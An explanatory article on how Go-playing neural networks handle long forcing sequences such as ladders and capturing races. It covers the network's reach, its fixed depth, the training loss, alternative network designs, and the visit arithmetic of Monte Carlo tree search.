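# Reading long forcing sequences in Go: move-predicting networks with and without tree search

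## Ladders, capturing races and programs that predict moves

A policy network for Go is a neural network that takes a position and gives each legal move a probability. A program can play using only this network, running it once per turn and choosing the most probable move without reading ahead. Such programs, called raw networks here, reach strong amateur level and above, but they misjudge forcing sequences, in which each move threatens a loss so large that the opponent has only one or two sensible replies. The usual remedy is Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which explores possible continuations before the program chooses its move.

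Ladders and capturing races are common forcing sequences in Go. Both can run for dozens of moves, but a person can check the result of simple ones by hand. This makes them good tests for a program that does not read ahead.

### The rules that matter

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the 361 intersections, or points, of a 19 × 19 grid. Stones don't move once placed, but the opponent can capture and remove them. Each player tries to control more of the board than the other.

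Stones of one colour that touch along the grid lines form a group, and diagonal contact does not count. The empty points next to a group are its liberties. A single stone in the open has four. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures it, removing all its stones. A group with one liberty left is in atari, which means the opponent can capture it on their next move.

An eye is an empty space that a group encloses. A stone that the opponent plays into a one-point eye has no liberties, so the move is legal only if it captures the group. A group with two separate eyes is therefore permanently safe, because the opponent would have to fill both at once. A group that cannot make two eyes has to connect to a safe group or capture some of the stones around it to survive.

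### A ladder, move by move

Go players name columns by letter, leaving out I, and rows by number from the bottom. Suppose Black has a lone stone at D4, and White has stones at C4, D3, D5 and E3. The black stone is in atari because its only liberty is E4.

Black runs to E4. The group now has two liberties, E5 and F4. White plays F4, which puts the group back in atari. Black runs to E5 and again has two liberties, E6 and F5. White plays E6. Black runs to F5, and White plays G5. Black runs to F6, and White plays F7. The pattern repeats every four moves, one column to the right and one row up, so the black stones form a staircase up the board.

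Black has no useful alternative at any step, since a move elsewhere lets White capture at once. Black can't counterattack either, because each white stone along the staircase keeps at least two liberties and would take at least two moves to capture, while White needs only one move to finish. White also has little choice. If White plays elsewhere or gives atari from the wrong side, Black gains a third liberty and escapes.

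On an otherwise empty board, the staircase runs into the upper right corner. Black plays the last stone at T18, on the edge, and the group then has a single liberty at T19. White fills it and captures 30 stones. From Black's first step at E4 to the capture, the line lasts 58 moves, 29 by each player. Amateurs read such lines routinely because they hardly branch.

One more black stone at Q16, an ordinary opening point in the far corner, twelve columns and twelve rows from D4, lets Black escape. The first 44 moves can go as before. With the 45th, Black reaches Q15, connects to the stone at Q16 and has three liberties instead of two. White can fill only one of them, so the group stays out of atari. White is also left with a long line of weak stones. A black stone at D6, for example, puts the white stones at D5 and E6 in atari together, and White can save only one.

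The stone at Q16 is a ladder breaker. Go Magic's glossary entry *Shicho* (Japanese for "ladder") describes a ladder breaker as a single well-placed stone in the ladder's path. The stone does not have to be exactly on the staircase. A black stone at J11 would also work, because as the fleeing group passed, it would put a white stone at J10 in atari and gain time to capture it.

The boards with and without the breaker at Q16 are identical near D4 and differ at only one of 361 points, but that point changes the right first move. Without the breaker, Black should abandon the D4 stone, since every further step adds to the loss. With it, Black can run, and White should not have started the chase.

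### Counting a capturing race

A capturing race (semeai in Japanese) is a fight between two neighbouring groups, neither of which has two eyes, so each must capture the other to live. In the simplest case, neither group has an eye and they share no liberties. Each player then fills the other's liberties one at a time, and players can work out the result by counting liberties.

Suppose two groups in a capturing race have six liberties each. The side to move captures on its sixth move, when the other side has played only five. If the other side had a seventh liberty, it would win instead, because it would play its sixth move before the first side could play its seventh.

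| Moves played | 6 against 6 (side to move first / other side) | 6 against 7 (side to move first / other side) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 / 6 | 6 / 7 |
| 2 | 5 / 5 | 5 / 6 |
| 10 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 2 |
| 11 | 1 / 0: first side captures | 1 / 1 |
| 12 | | 0 / 1: other side captures |

In general, if the side to move has *a* liberties and the opponent has *b*, the side to move captures on its *b*-th move. The opponent needs *a* moves to capture and has made *b* − 1 by then, so the side to move wins exactly when *a* is at least *b*.

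Shared liberties complicate this, because a player who fills one takes a liberty from both groups. Nakamura (2009), in *Counting liberties in Go capturing races*, gives a formula, due to the computer scientist Martin Müller, that covers them. Let Δ be the attacker's lead in liberties outside the shared area and S the number of shared liberties. The attacker, moving first, can win if Δ ≥ F, where

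- F = S if there are no shared liberties or the defender has an eye;
- F = S − 1 if there are shared liberties and the defender has no eye.

When S = 0, this is the plain rule above. With three shared liberties and no eyes, the attacker needs a lead of two. If neither side has a large enough lead, both groups may stay on the board in a standoff (seki), where the first player to fill a shared liberty loses.

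The formula applies only where the attacker can fill each liberty directly. Nakamura shows a white group with three liberties that takes four moves to capture, because Black first has to protect the attacking stones. In other positions, the number of liberties depends on who plays there first. The count may also depend on who is attacking. In an example from *Semeai 101*, a lesson by the online school Nordic Go Dojo, each side has 5 liberties when White attacks, but if Black attacked the same white group, Black would have 3 liberties and White 7.

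Such races can be very long. One of Nakamura's whole-board problems takes 49 moves to reach the capture, although the race is settled by the eleventh. The remaining moves only fill in liberties, provided the players have counted correctly.

### Policy networks and value networks

An early policy network by Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014), in *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, has the parts that most later ones share. Its input is a stack of 36 planes, each a 19 × 19 grid of zeros and ones. Three planes mark black stones, white stones and empty points. Others encode the number of liberties, how recently a player placed a stone, or which moves are legal. Twelve convolutional layers process the stack. At every point on the board, each layer computes new numbers from those in a small square around that point, using the same weights everywhere. The square is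 5 × 5 points in the first layer and 3 × 3 in the rest. The last step turns the results into 361 probabilities, one for each point. Without tree search, the network plays the point with the highest probability.

The training data were about 27 million positions from human games on KGS, an internet Go server. For each position, training adjusted the weights to raise the probability of the move the human had played. The network's first choice matched the human's move in 55% of positions held back from training. That figure is an average over all kinds of moves, so it is a limited measure of how well the network handles forcing sequences. Tian and Zhu (2015), in *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction*, point out that a network could predict most ordinary moves from local patterns and still lose by missing the one or two critical ones. The first move of a ladder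 is often one of these critical moves.

Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, built on this design for AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that was the first to defeat a professional without a handicap. They trained a policy network on human moves, then had it play against earlier versions of itself and adjusted its weights to favour moves from games it won. They also used self-play games to train a value network, which has similar layers but returns one number, an estimate of who will win from the position. It learned from 30 million positions, each from a different game, because neighbouring positions in a game look almost alike and have the same winner. When they trained on complete human games instead, the network memorised results and did much worse on new positions.

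*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that used no human games. A single network with parameters θ takes a position *s* and returns (**p**, *v*) = *f*<sub>θ</sub>(*s*), where **p** is the list of move probabilities and *v* is the value. Its 17 input planes hold only the stones of each side over the last eight positions and the colour to play. They do not include liberties, so the network has to compute them from the stones.

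Training started from random play. At every move of a self-play game, a tree search with 1,600 simulations produced improved move probabilities **π**, and the end of the game gave a result *z* of +1 or −1. Training then reduced the loss

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + *c*‖θ‖².

The first term penalises a wrong estimate of the winner. The second is smallest when the network's probabilities match those of the search, and the third keeps the weights small. The second term is the most relevant to forced lines because it trains the network to produce, in one pass, moves that the search found by playing lines forward. A network trained on human moves learns something similar less directly, to the extent that the humans had read the position before they moved.

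### Tree search, and a word with two meanings

Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of positions, starting from the one on the board. Each simulation starts at the root and follows moves down the tree, favouring those with good results so far and those with a high prior, which is the probability the policy network gave the move before search. AlphaGo-type programs call this selection rule PUCT. When the simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the program evaluates the position, adds it to the tree, and uses the result to update the average value of every move along the path. After a fixed number of simulations or a fixed time, the program normally plays the move with the most visits (simulations that passed through it). AlphaGo evaluated new positions with both its value network and a random playout, a fast game played to the end by a crude policy. AlphaGo Zero used only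 its network.

The literature uses the word "rollout" for both the simulation and the playout. In the AlphaGo paper, Silver and colleagues use it for the playout, the fast game from a new position to the end. Maddison and colleagues, and Tian and Zhu, use it to measure search effort, so 1,000 rollouts are 1,000 simulations from the root. Maddison and colleagues list Pachi, an older search program, at 100,000 rollouts per move, and the AlphaGo paper lists the same setting as 100,000 simulations per move. AlphaGo Zero uses no rollouts in the first sense but 1,600 per move during training in the second, so a reader who confused the two would think it doesn't search at all.

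### Explicit and learned lookahead

A raw network that chooses E4 in the ladder above commits Black to a line whose end is up to 58 moves away, without generating any position after E4, including the one in which the staircase meets Q16 or the edge. The same is true of the first move of a race at 6 against 7. How often is the choice still right, and what makes it right?

The answer depends on whether "lookahead" means explicit or learned lookahead. In explicit lookahead, a program generates positions that could arise later and evaluates them, as tree search does. A raw network does not do this, so in this sense Silver and colleagues are correct to describe the raw network of AlphaGo Zero as playing "without using any lookahead". But it might still have learned lookahead, meaning that its layers carry out an equivalent computation, for instance by passing information along the diagonal from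 D4 until it meets a stone or the edge. Only tests on the network can show whether it does this.

Good answers alone do not show that a network is reading ahead either. A person who counts six liberties against seven can predict the result of a twelve-move line without imagining any of the moves, and a network could learn to count in the same way. It could also have learned that runs like E4 tend to succeed when there is a friendly stone somewhere in the opposite corner. That is a fair rule of thumb, but it fails whenever the stone is a little off the path.

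The input planes can also make it harder to distinguish networks that use search from those that don't. One of the 36 planes used by Maddison and colleagues marks every point where a move would start a successful ladder capture. Ordinary code must read out the ladder to fill in that plane, so the network receives the result of an explicit search even if it does no search itself. Other planes give the number of liberties after each possible move, which amounts to looking one move ahead. AlphaGo Zero's 17 planes include no such information, so its raw network is a clearer example of prediction without search.

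Tian and Zhu trained some versions of their program, darkforest, to predict the next three moves at once, the player's own and the opponent's, from the current position. This approach falls between predicting only the next move and explicit lookahead. The network never receives the board position that would follow the first of the three moves, but the training favors features that carry information about how play will continue.

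AlphaGo Zero learned ladders much later in training than other basic tactics, which surprised Silver and colleagues because ladders are among the first things human beginners learn. The program searched at every move during training, so the delay doesn't measure the network alone. Tian and Zhu report that their raw networks sometimes let a large group die in a capturing race and, rarely, lost to a ladder. They suggest the ladder losses occur because ladders are rare in actual games. This is plausible, since strong players seldom play out a ladder when both can see how it ends, so game records contain few complete ones. If rarity is the whole explanation, adding more ladders to the training data should fix the problem. But if the problem is how much a fixed number of layers can work out about a 58-move line, extra examples will help only with ladders up to a certain length.

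## What a single pass through a network can compute about a forced line

Two possible reasons why raw networks misread ladders are a shortage of examples and a fixed number of layers. Others concern how far information travels from layer to layer, how abruptly the right answer changes, and how small errors add up over a long line. Some of these reasons are much stronger than others, and all of them must be consistent with how much the networks get right. Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo from scratch, finds that success harder to explain than the mistakes. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Eric Jang*, he wonders "how a ten-layer network can amortize the simulation of something so deep", meaning that training somehow packs the results of a very long search into a very short computation.

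### Reach

Each 3 × 3 convolutional layer carries information one point in any direction, including diagonally, and a 5 × 5 layer carries it two points. The network of Maddison and colleagues has one 5 × 5 layer and eleven 3 × 3 layers, so its score for a move can depend on stones up to 2 + 11 = 13 points away.

That is barely enough for the ladder that starts at D4. Black's first move is at E4, and the breaker at Q16 is eleven columns and twelve rows away, just within reach. The corner at T19, where the ladder ends if nothing stops it, is fifteen rows away. Stones on the top two lines can't affect the score at E4, except through input planes that ordinary code fills in beforehand.

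Later networks consist of residual blocks, each of which applies two 3 × 3 layers and adds the result to the block's input. AlphaGo Zero and two open-source programs, Facebook's ELF OpenGo and David Wu's KataGo, all had versions with 20 blocks. Including the first layer, a 20-block network has 41 layers, which can carry information up to 41 points. No two points on the board are more than 18 rows or columns apart, so information can cross the board and return in 36 layers.

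Limited reach can explain why an early network missed a distant breaker, but not why a 20-block network makes errors. Still, in Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu points out that a purely convolutional network uses many layers just to move information across the board. A signal from Q16 has to pass through twelve successive layers before it can influence E4, and training has to find weights that preserve it.

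### Fixed depth

A 41-layer network performs the same amount of computation whether a forced line lasts four moves or 58. If it simulated the line at one move per layer, it would run out of layers before the end of the D4 ladder.

A straight ladder does not require this. The staircase moves one diagonal step every four moves, so 58 moves cover only about 15 steps. A network could start at the far edge and work backwards. At each layer, it would record for every point whether a black group running through that point would escape, based on the stones nearby and the record one step further up the diagonal. It would need about 15 layers to bring the answer back to E4, and a few more to summarise the stones around each point.

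An even shorter method ignores the order of the moves. A single extra black stone breaks this ladder only if it stands on one of six neighbouring diagonals, which hold fewer than 100 points along the ladder's path. A circuit that combines its inputs in pairs can check in seven rounds whether any of 100 points holds a black stone, because seven rounds cover up to 2⁷ = 128 inputs. This check is enough if the path is otherwise empty, but if the path contains stones of both colours, the network also has to work out which stone the ladder meets first.

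*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) gives a precise way to count the serial steps in a computation. The measure was developed for language models but applies to any neural network. It treats a computation as a circuit of elementary operations with at most two inputs each, such as addition or multiplication. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest chain in which each operation needs the previous result. A network's depth is the smallest depth of any circuit that computes the same function and whose size is at most polynomial in the number of parameters. Without the size limit, a lookup table with the right answer for every input would count as shallow, even though nobody could build one for Go's roughly 10¹⁷⁰ positions.

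Finding the true depth is usually impractical, but counting the network's sequential steps gives an upper bound. In a 20-block network with 256 numbers per point, a typical 3 × 3 layer multiplies 9 × 256 = 2,304 numbers by weights (one step), adds the products in pairs (12 steps) and applies a simple non-linear function (one step). Over 41 layers, that is about 570 steps, or roughly ten for each move of the 58-move ladder. This bound leaves room even for a fairly literal simulation of the ladder, so we can't use it to show that the network is too shallow.

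### The hardest ladders and the ordinary ones

Some ladders are far harder than the one at D4. *Ladders Are PSPACE-Complete* (Crâşmaru and Tromp, 2001) proved that deciding whether a ladder works is, in general, among the hardest problems in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with input size, however long the computation takes. The theorem is about boards of any size, because a 19 × 19 board has only finitely many positions.

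Proofs of this kind turn each instance of a problem already known to be PSPACE-complete into a Go position in which the ladder works exactly when the answer to that instance is yes. Crâşmaru and Tromp closely followed an earlier construction by Lichtenstein and Sipser, in which the whole game depends on capturing one large group. Such positions must give the players real choices, whereas an ordinary ladder offers almost none.

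If P ≠ PSPACE, as most computer scientists believe, no polynomial-time method can decide every ladder. That rules out both a perfect policy network of practical size and perfect play by a tree search with a practical budget, so the theorem does little to explain why the same network plays better with search than without it. It also doesn't show that ladders are unusually hard. Wolfe's *Go Endgames Are PSPACE-Hard* proves a similar result for endgames made up of small, separate areas, and cites proofs that Go as a whole is at least as hard.

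There is also a general objection to drawing practical lessons from such theorems, which UC Irvine's *Computational Complexity of Games and Puzzles* quotes from *Winning Ways*, a book on the mathematics of games: "this asymptotic result says little about the difficulties of calculating good strategies". The objection is largely right for ladders. In the 2019 forum thread *Combinatoric ladder*, KataGo's author estimates that a simple program can settle most ladders, even those that cross the whole board, by checking a few hundred to a few thousand positions.

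He also built an exception, a position in which the fleeing side has six mostly independent branches and can choose how far to run along each one before moving to the next. With 10 to 20 choices per branch, a naive program has to refute between 1 million and 64 million combinations. He still considers the problem fairly easy for people, presumably because they can check each branch separately. Another player replied with a composed ladder of 177 moves, which he judged much easier for a simple program. The amount of search needed depends much more on how much a ladder branches than on its length.

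For a single pass, the length of a forced line can matter even when the line has no branches. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul et al., 2025) calls a problem inherently serial if no network of polynomial width can solve it with a depth that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the input size. One of its examples is Rule 110, in which eight simple rules turn each row of black and white cells into the next. In general, the only efficient way to find a cell many rows down is to compute the rows in between. Networks with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, even if their layers are made wider. Circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve every problem in this class.

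Liu and colleagues conclude that such networks can't solve inherently serial problems in general. Their conclusion relies on the widely held but unproven belief that some problems solvable in polynomial time are inherently serial. They also list limits to their argument. A parallel shortcut may cover most cases in practice, or an approximate answer may be good enough. For the hardest problems, the main obstacle is the total amount of computation, regardless of its order.

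A network can check a straight ladder in parallel by looking along six diagonals, without playing out the moves. The ladders in Crâşmaru and Tromp's proof require too much computation, whether parallel or sequential. The argument that a network's fixed depth limits its reading is most convincing for ladders that branch little but change direction when they run into other stones, because each turn depends on where the previous one led. Each diagonal step takes four moves, so a 177-move ladder takes about 44 steps, and a network that advanced one step per layer would need more than 41 layers. Such ladders occur mostly in composed problems, and programs also misread much simpler ones.

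### One stone and the opposite answer

In the D4 ladder, a black stone at J11 lets Black escape, but White still captures everything if the stone is at J12, where it touches neither the staircase nor any of the white stones along it. Moving the stone by one point therefore reverses the right decision at E4, seven rows below J11. Maddison and colleagues mention this feature of Go, writing that sharp tactics produce "steep non-linearities" in the value of positions.

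Neural networks usually learn smoother patterns first. Training changes the weights in small steps, and a change that raises the probability of a move in one position tends to raise it in similar ones. The loss function of AlphaGo Zero also penalises large weights, which discourages a strong response to any single input. A network may therefore learn early that running is better when there are black stones in the upper right, and only much later learn which points matter.

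This makes ladders slow to learn, but it doesn't limit what a network can represent. Filling a group's last liberty also changes the result with one stone, and networks learn to recognise atari well. In atari, though, the decisive stone is always next to the group, and the pattern occurs in almost every game. In a ladder, the decisive stone may be anywhere along a narrow band, and the network has far fewer examples to learn from.

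### What the training loss rewards

Training minimises the average loss over all positions, and long ladders contribute little to it. Suppose one position in 1,000 depends on a long ladder, and the network gives the right move there a probability of only 1%. The loss in that position is −ln 0.01 ≈ 4.6, but it adds only 0.0046 to the average. The network could offset this by raising the probability of the right move from 50% to 50.25% in every other position. Even if it picked the wrong move in all the ladder positions, its accuracy would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points.

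In Maddison and colleagues' results, average accuracy depends little on distant stones. A three-layer version of their network, with a reach of only four or five points, predicted 48.0% of human moves, and the twelve-layer version predicted 55.2%. They also report that the input plane marking successful ladder captures brought only a small benefit and that their results would have been qualitatively similar without it, so average accuracy can't show whether a network reads ladders.

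Human game records make the problem worse because they contain few complete ladders. Barratt and Pan (2019), in *Playing Go without Game Tree Search Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, write that, with some exceptions, ladders are "never played out" beyond low amateur level. In such games, a strong player may leave a stone in atari and play elsewhere. A network trained on them can learn to copy that choice without learning what would have happened at the far end of the board.

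However, Barratt and Pan add that players at all levels still consider ladders, so positions in which a ladder could start are probably much more common than complete ladders. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *ELF OpenGo*, also generated about 20 million self-play games to train their program. Even if only one game in 1,000 had depended on a long ladder, the program would have had 20,000 examples, yet it never fully mastered ladders.

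Self-play can leave errors uncorrected because one network plays both sides. If the network wrongly predicts that a certain ladder works, the side being chased will usually give up the stones, and the game won't reach the position where the ladder fails. Search and random exploration during training correct some of these errors, but only when they follow the line far enough to find the mistake.

The closest test of whether extra examples fix such errors involves large encircled groups, which KataGo used to misjudge. Wu told Go Magic that after he added hand-made examples to the training data, the program judged the vast majority of these positions correctly but still failed on some. He blames the number of possible combinations. Even an ordinary capturing race can vary in its liberties, eye sizes, ko fights and number of groups, and no training set covers every mixture. For ordinary ladders,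 the training loss and data together probably explain more of the errors than network depth does, since a 20-block network has enough layers to read them but training does little to make it use those layers that way.

### Small errors over forty moves

Errors also accumulate when a network plays a line out. If it chooses correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, its chance of playing both sides of a 40-move line without a mistake is 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 67%. If it plays only one side, it makes 20 of the moves, and the chance rises to 0.99²⁰ ≈ 82%.

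Independence is a poor assumption for a ladder. The moves in the middle look alike and are almost all forced, so a network that gets one right will probably get the next one right as well. The decision to start is much harder. And if the network has overlooked a breaker, the same oversight can affect many moves in a row. An average of 99% per move is compatible with very different results:

| How the errors occur over 40 moves | Chance of no error |
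|---|---|
| Never two in the same line | 60% |
| Independently, 1% at every move | 67% |
| Independently, 36% at the first move and 0.1% at each of the others | 62% |
| All in the same lines | 99% |

In the third row, the network starts the wrong ladder, or fails to start the right one, more than a third of the time, even though its average is still 99%. The total is close to the second row's, but the cause is different, so training the network on the forced moves would hardly help.

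The calculation also treats all errors as equally serious and leaves out that a raw network runs again after every move. As the ladder approaches Q16, the breaker is closer to the move being chosen and easier to take into account, but by then White has already built a long line of weak stones. Compounding therefore applies to playing out a line, or to any method that predicts its end by following the network's own choices. It can't explain a wrong first move, which the network chooses in one pass.

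### Convolution and its alternatives

Tian and colleagues suspect that convolutional networks lack the right inductive bias for ladders. On this view, the networks memorise specific situations because their design does not favour the kind of rule that ladders follow.

A convolutional layer uses the same weights at every point, so a pattern learned in one corner carries over to the others. But each layer has its own weights, so the network would have to learn a rule such as "move one step up the diagonal and check again" separately in layer after layer. Nothing in the design ensures that a network that handles eight-step ladders can also handle twelve-step ones. It may be easier for the network to memorize common cases.

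The evidence for memorisation is indirect. The ten-layer network of Maddison and colleagues predicted 55% of the moves in its training data and 54.5% of those in new games, so it had clearly not memorised whole positions. It could still have stored many smaller situations that recur from game to game, which this comparison wouldn't reveal.

Several designers have tried to make networks better at using information from the whole board. Barratt and Pan added diagonal filters for ladders, up to 39 × 39 points, large enough to span the board from any point. Their network predicted 47% of professional moves, but they did not report results for ladders separately, so the filters' effect on ladder reading is unknown.

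*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020) uses a more general method, global pooling. At several places in KataGo's network, a pooling layer computes the mean and maximum of a set of numbers over the whole board and passes the results to every point. This removes what Wu calls the "limited perceptual radius" of convolution, and it clearly improved the later stages of training. Global pooling suits questions such as who is ahead or whether a useful threat exists somewhere. A ladder depends on the exact location of stones, which a mean or maximum discards unless earlier layers have already picked out the right diagonals.

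A transformer layer keeps the location while letting each point draw directly on information from any other, using weights that depend on the contents of both. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared a network of ten residual blocks with one that mixed residual and transformer blocks, both trained on the same collection of human games. The mixed network recognised ladders with 80% accuracy, against 59% for the residual network. Information can already travel at least 20 points through ten residual blocks, enough to cover the board, so reach can't account for the difference. This result is the best support for the suspicion about inductive bias, although the mixed network still got one ladder in five wrong.

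Adding transformer layers does not always make a network stronger. In the same team's tests on a 9 × 9 board, a purely transformer network won 40% of its games against a set of KataGo opponents, a purely convolutional one won 55%, and the best mixture won 61%. KataGo has since added transformer networks. *Transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, an announcement by AI Sensei, a game-review service that uses them, promises "fewer misreads in complicated fights" but gives no figures for ladders.

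Some whole-board errors also occur without convolution. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained a Go program with a vision transformer in place of a convolutional network. They found that opponents could still beat it by luring it into forming a large ring-shaped group and capturing it. On the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, they rate the program just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits per move, so generally weak play is an unlikely explanation. They suspect that self-play training is the cause. Errors in reading ladders may have a different cause.

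A recurrent network applies the same layers repeatedly, which addresses fixed depth more directly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give upper bounds on how depth grows with input length *T* for networks with *L* layers and *D* numbers per position. The bound for one pass of a transformer is of order *L*(log *T* + log *D*), so doubling the length adds very little. For a recurrent network it is of order (*L* + *T*) log *D*, which grows in proportion to length once *T* is large. A recurrent Go network could in principle learn one rule for a diagonal step and apply it 15 times to the D4 ladder and 44 times to the 177-move one.

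Experiments on simpler tasks suggest that recurrence does help. In *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (2024), networks had to decide whether strings of up to 500 symbols followed a given rule, and two kinds of recurrent network beat transformers on most of the rules. However, recurrence suits reading a string from left to right, and a network reading a ladder isn't given the moves in order. Liu and colleagues add that recurrence often makes training less stable. Tree search adds steps without changing the network, by placing the next stone on the board and running the same network again.

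## How tree search reads a forced line, and how it can miss one

A program with Monte Carlo tree search can follow a ladder to the stone or edge that decides it if enough of its simulations go down that line. The network's estimates steer the simulations, so the network errors that search is meant to correct also affect which moves it explores.

### One simulation, step by step

For each move *a* from a position *s* in the search tree, the program stores the prior *P*(*s*, *a*), the number of visits *N*(*s*, *a*) and the average value *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the simulations that passed through that move. Silver and colleagues describe AlphaGo Zero's version of this search, and KataGo's is similar.

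In the selection step of each simulation, the program moves down the tree, at every position choosing the move with the highest PUCT score:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *c*<sub>puct</sub> *P*(*s*, *a*) √*N*(*s*) / (1 + *N*(*s*, *a*))

Here *N*(*s*) is the total number of visits to all moves from *s*, and *c*<sub>puct</sub> is a constant that sets how much the program explores. Wu used 1.1 for KataGo. The first term favours moves that have done well so far. The second is an exploration bonus, large for moves with a high prior and few visits. It shrinks when the program tries the move and grows slowly while it tries others. *Q* is always from the point of view of the player to move, so the program looks for good moves for both sides.

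Suppose the search has visited a position in the D4 ladder 100 times, with Black to move. Values range from 0 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Running to E4 has a prior of 0.6 and 80 visits averaging 0.52. A move elsewhere has a prior of 0.3 and 20 visits averaging 0.50. With a constant of 1.1, E4 scores 0.60 and the move elsewhere scores 0.66, so the next simulation tries the move elsewhere, even though its average is lower.

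When a simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the program adds it (expansion) and runs the network on it once to get its priors and value (evaluation). In the backup step, it averages this value into every move along the path, switching the point of view at each turn, and adds one to each move's visit count.

In match play, AlphaGo Zero then chooses the move with the most visits. Visit counts are more reliable than averages because a move with two visits can have a high average by luck, while a move usually gets hundreds of visits only if its average stays high. The program keeps the part of the tree that follows from the moves actually played and continues searching from there on its next turn.

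### Random playouts and value networks

Older programs evaluated new positions with random playouts instead of a value network. The program doesn't have to judge an unfinished position, because each playout continues to the end of the game, where the rules decide the winner. But a playout gives only a win or a loss between two weak players, so the program has to average many playouts. In the middle of a ladder, a single bad move by either side can reverse the outcome. The average then partly reflects which side the playout policy plays worse, and running more playouts doesn't remove that bias. Capturing races cause a similar problem.

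A single evaluation by a value network is more informative than a random playout. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2012), in *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods*, measured the benefit of such estimates in chess, using a hand-written evaluation function instead of a network. A tree search that used this function scored 55% with 50 simulations and 96.5% with 1,000 against a tree search that used random playouts and 10,000 simulations. But even with 50,000 simulations, it was only about as strong as a search that checked every sequence two moves deep with the same function, so good evaluation did not make up for the way the tree search chose which lines to follow.

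A value network that misses a ladder breaker may repeat the error at dozens of positions along the ladder, and the search includes all of these wrong values in its averages.

### Why ladders suit search

The D4 ladder hardly branches. Its 58 moves and the ataris White could give from the wrong side produce fewer than 100 positions. If the priors always favored the right move, each simulation would extend the line by one move, and the 58th would reach the capture.

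The result is also easy to evaluate. Either White has just captured 30 stones, or Black has connected to the breaker and has three liberties. The decisive stones are now next to each other, so the network no longer has to relate E4 to a stone on the other side of the board.

Longer lines are much harder to read when the losing side has real choices. Ramanujan and colleagues built artificial games with two moves at every turn and hid a winning strategy in them. In a single-player game, a search can settle on one good path and ignore the rest, but in a two-player game the losing side keeps switching to replies that the search has not yet refuted. If the decisive move is at depth *d*, this can force the search through 2<sup>*d*/2</sup> paths, or about a million at depth 40. In a ladder, the losing side usually has only one reply worth considering, so the search mostly just has to follow the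 line.

### Running out of visits

A search can still run out of visits before the end of the line. Suppose each move on the line receives a fixed share of the visits to the position before it, and the rest go to alternatives. The table shows how many of 1,600 visits reach different depths along the line.

| Share kept at each move | After 20 moves | After 40 moves | After 58 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
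| 80% | 18 | 0.2 | 0.004 |
| 90% | 195 | 24 | 4 |
| 95% | 574 | 206 | 82 |
| 99% | 1,309 | 1,070 | 893 |

At 80% per move, the program would need about 7,500 visits for an average of one to reach the end of a 40-move line, and about 420,000 for a 58-move line. At 95%, 1,600 visits are more than enough for either.

The share of visits that a forced move gets depends partly on the policy network. Wu notes that when all moves have the same value, PUCT distributes visits roughly in proportion to the priors. A prior of 0.95 on each forced move therefore makes deep reading possible, but 0.8 may not be enough. This calculation is pessimistic for ladders, because ignoring an atari usually loses stones at once. After a few visits, the alternatives have low average values, so the forced move gets a larger share than its prior.

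Ladders that begin inside the tree get fewer visits. If a variation leading to a ladder receives 5% of the 1,600 visits, the ladder starts with 80. If each move keeps 90% of the visits, about one is left after 40 moves. In MikeKyle's forum thread *Deep learning and ladder blindness*, another player makes the same point about Leela Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaGo Zero. He writes that if the policy network always suggests the ladder move, search can check ladders on or near the current board, but ladders deeper in the search remain a problem.

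### A move with a low prior

The program may also fail to try the critical move at all. Suppose the best-looking move has a value of 0.55 and a prior of 0.9, while the critical move has a prior of 0.001. The program has not tried the critical move, so it assigns it a starting value of 0.50. This is what AlphaGo Zero does, since its untried moves start at 0 on a scale from −1 to 1. If nearly all *N* visits so far went to the first move, the critical move gets its first visit when

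0.50 + 1.1 × 0.001 × √*N* > 0.55 + 1.1 × 0.9 × √*N* / (1 + *N*).

This happens after about 3,600 visits, more than twice the 1,600 per move that AlphaGo Zero used during training. With a prior of 0.01, it would take only about 145 visits. The best-known example of a strong move that a program had given a very low prior is Lee Sedol's move 78 in his one win against AlphaGo in 2016.

The timing of a move's first visit also depends on its starting value, which KataGo sets below the value of the current position by 0.2 × √*P*<sub>explored</sub>, where *P*<sub>explored</sub> is the total prior of the moves already tried. In this example, the starting value drops to about 0.36, and the search first tries the move after about 31,500 visits. A lower starting value saves visits when the policy network is right about which moves to ignore, but the search takes longer to try a good move if the network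 gives it too low a prior.

As the forum user Uberdude points out in *Confirmation bias in neural nets?*, a search needs little exploration to read a ladder deeply but more to find an overlooked move. Raising *c*<sub>puct</sub> makes the search try unlikely moves sooner but takes visits away from the forced line at every step.

### Averages that change slowly

Even after a search finds the refutation of a bad move, the move's average includes all the earlier, mistaken evaluations. Suppose a move has *N* visits averaging *Q*, its true value is *v*, and a rival move has a value *r* between the two. If every further visit returns *v*, the number needed to bring the average down to the rival's is

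*n* = *N* (*Q* − *r*) / (*r* − *v*).

Suppose a move has averaged 0.60 over 400 visits, but its true value is 0.10 and a rival move averages 0.50. If further visits return the true value, the first move's average falls below the rival's only after more than 400 × 0.10 / 0.40 = 100 of them. The exploration bonus may make the search switch earlier if the rival has few visits. But the final choice depends on visit counts, so if the rival has 50 visits when the first move reaches 500, it needs more than 450 more to overtake it. In total, the correction takes over 550 visits, about a third of a 1,600-visit search.

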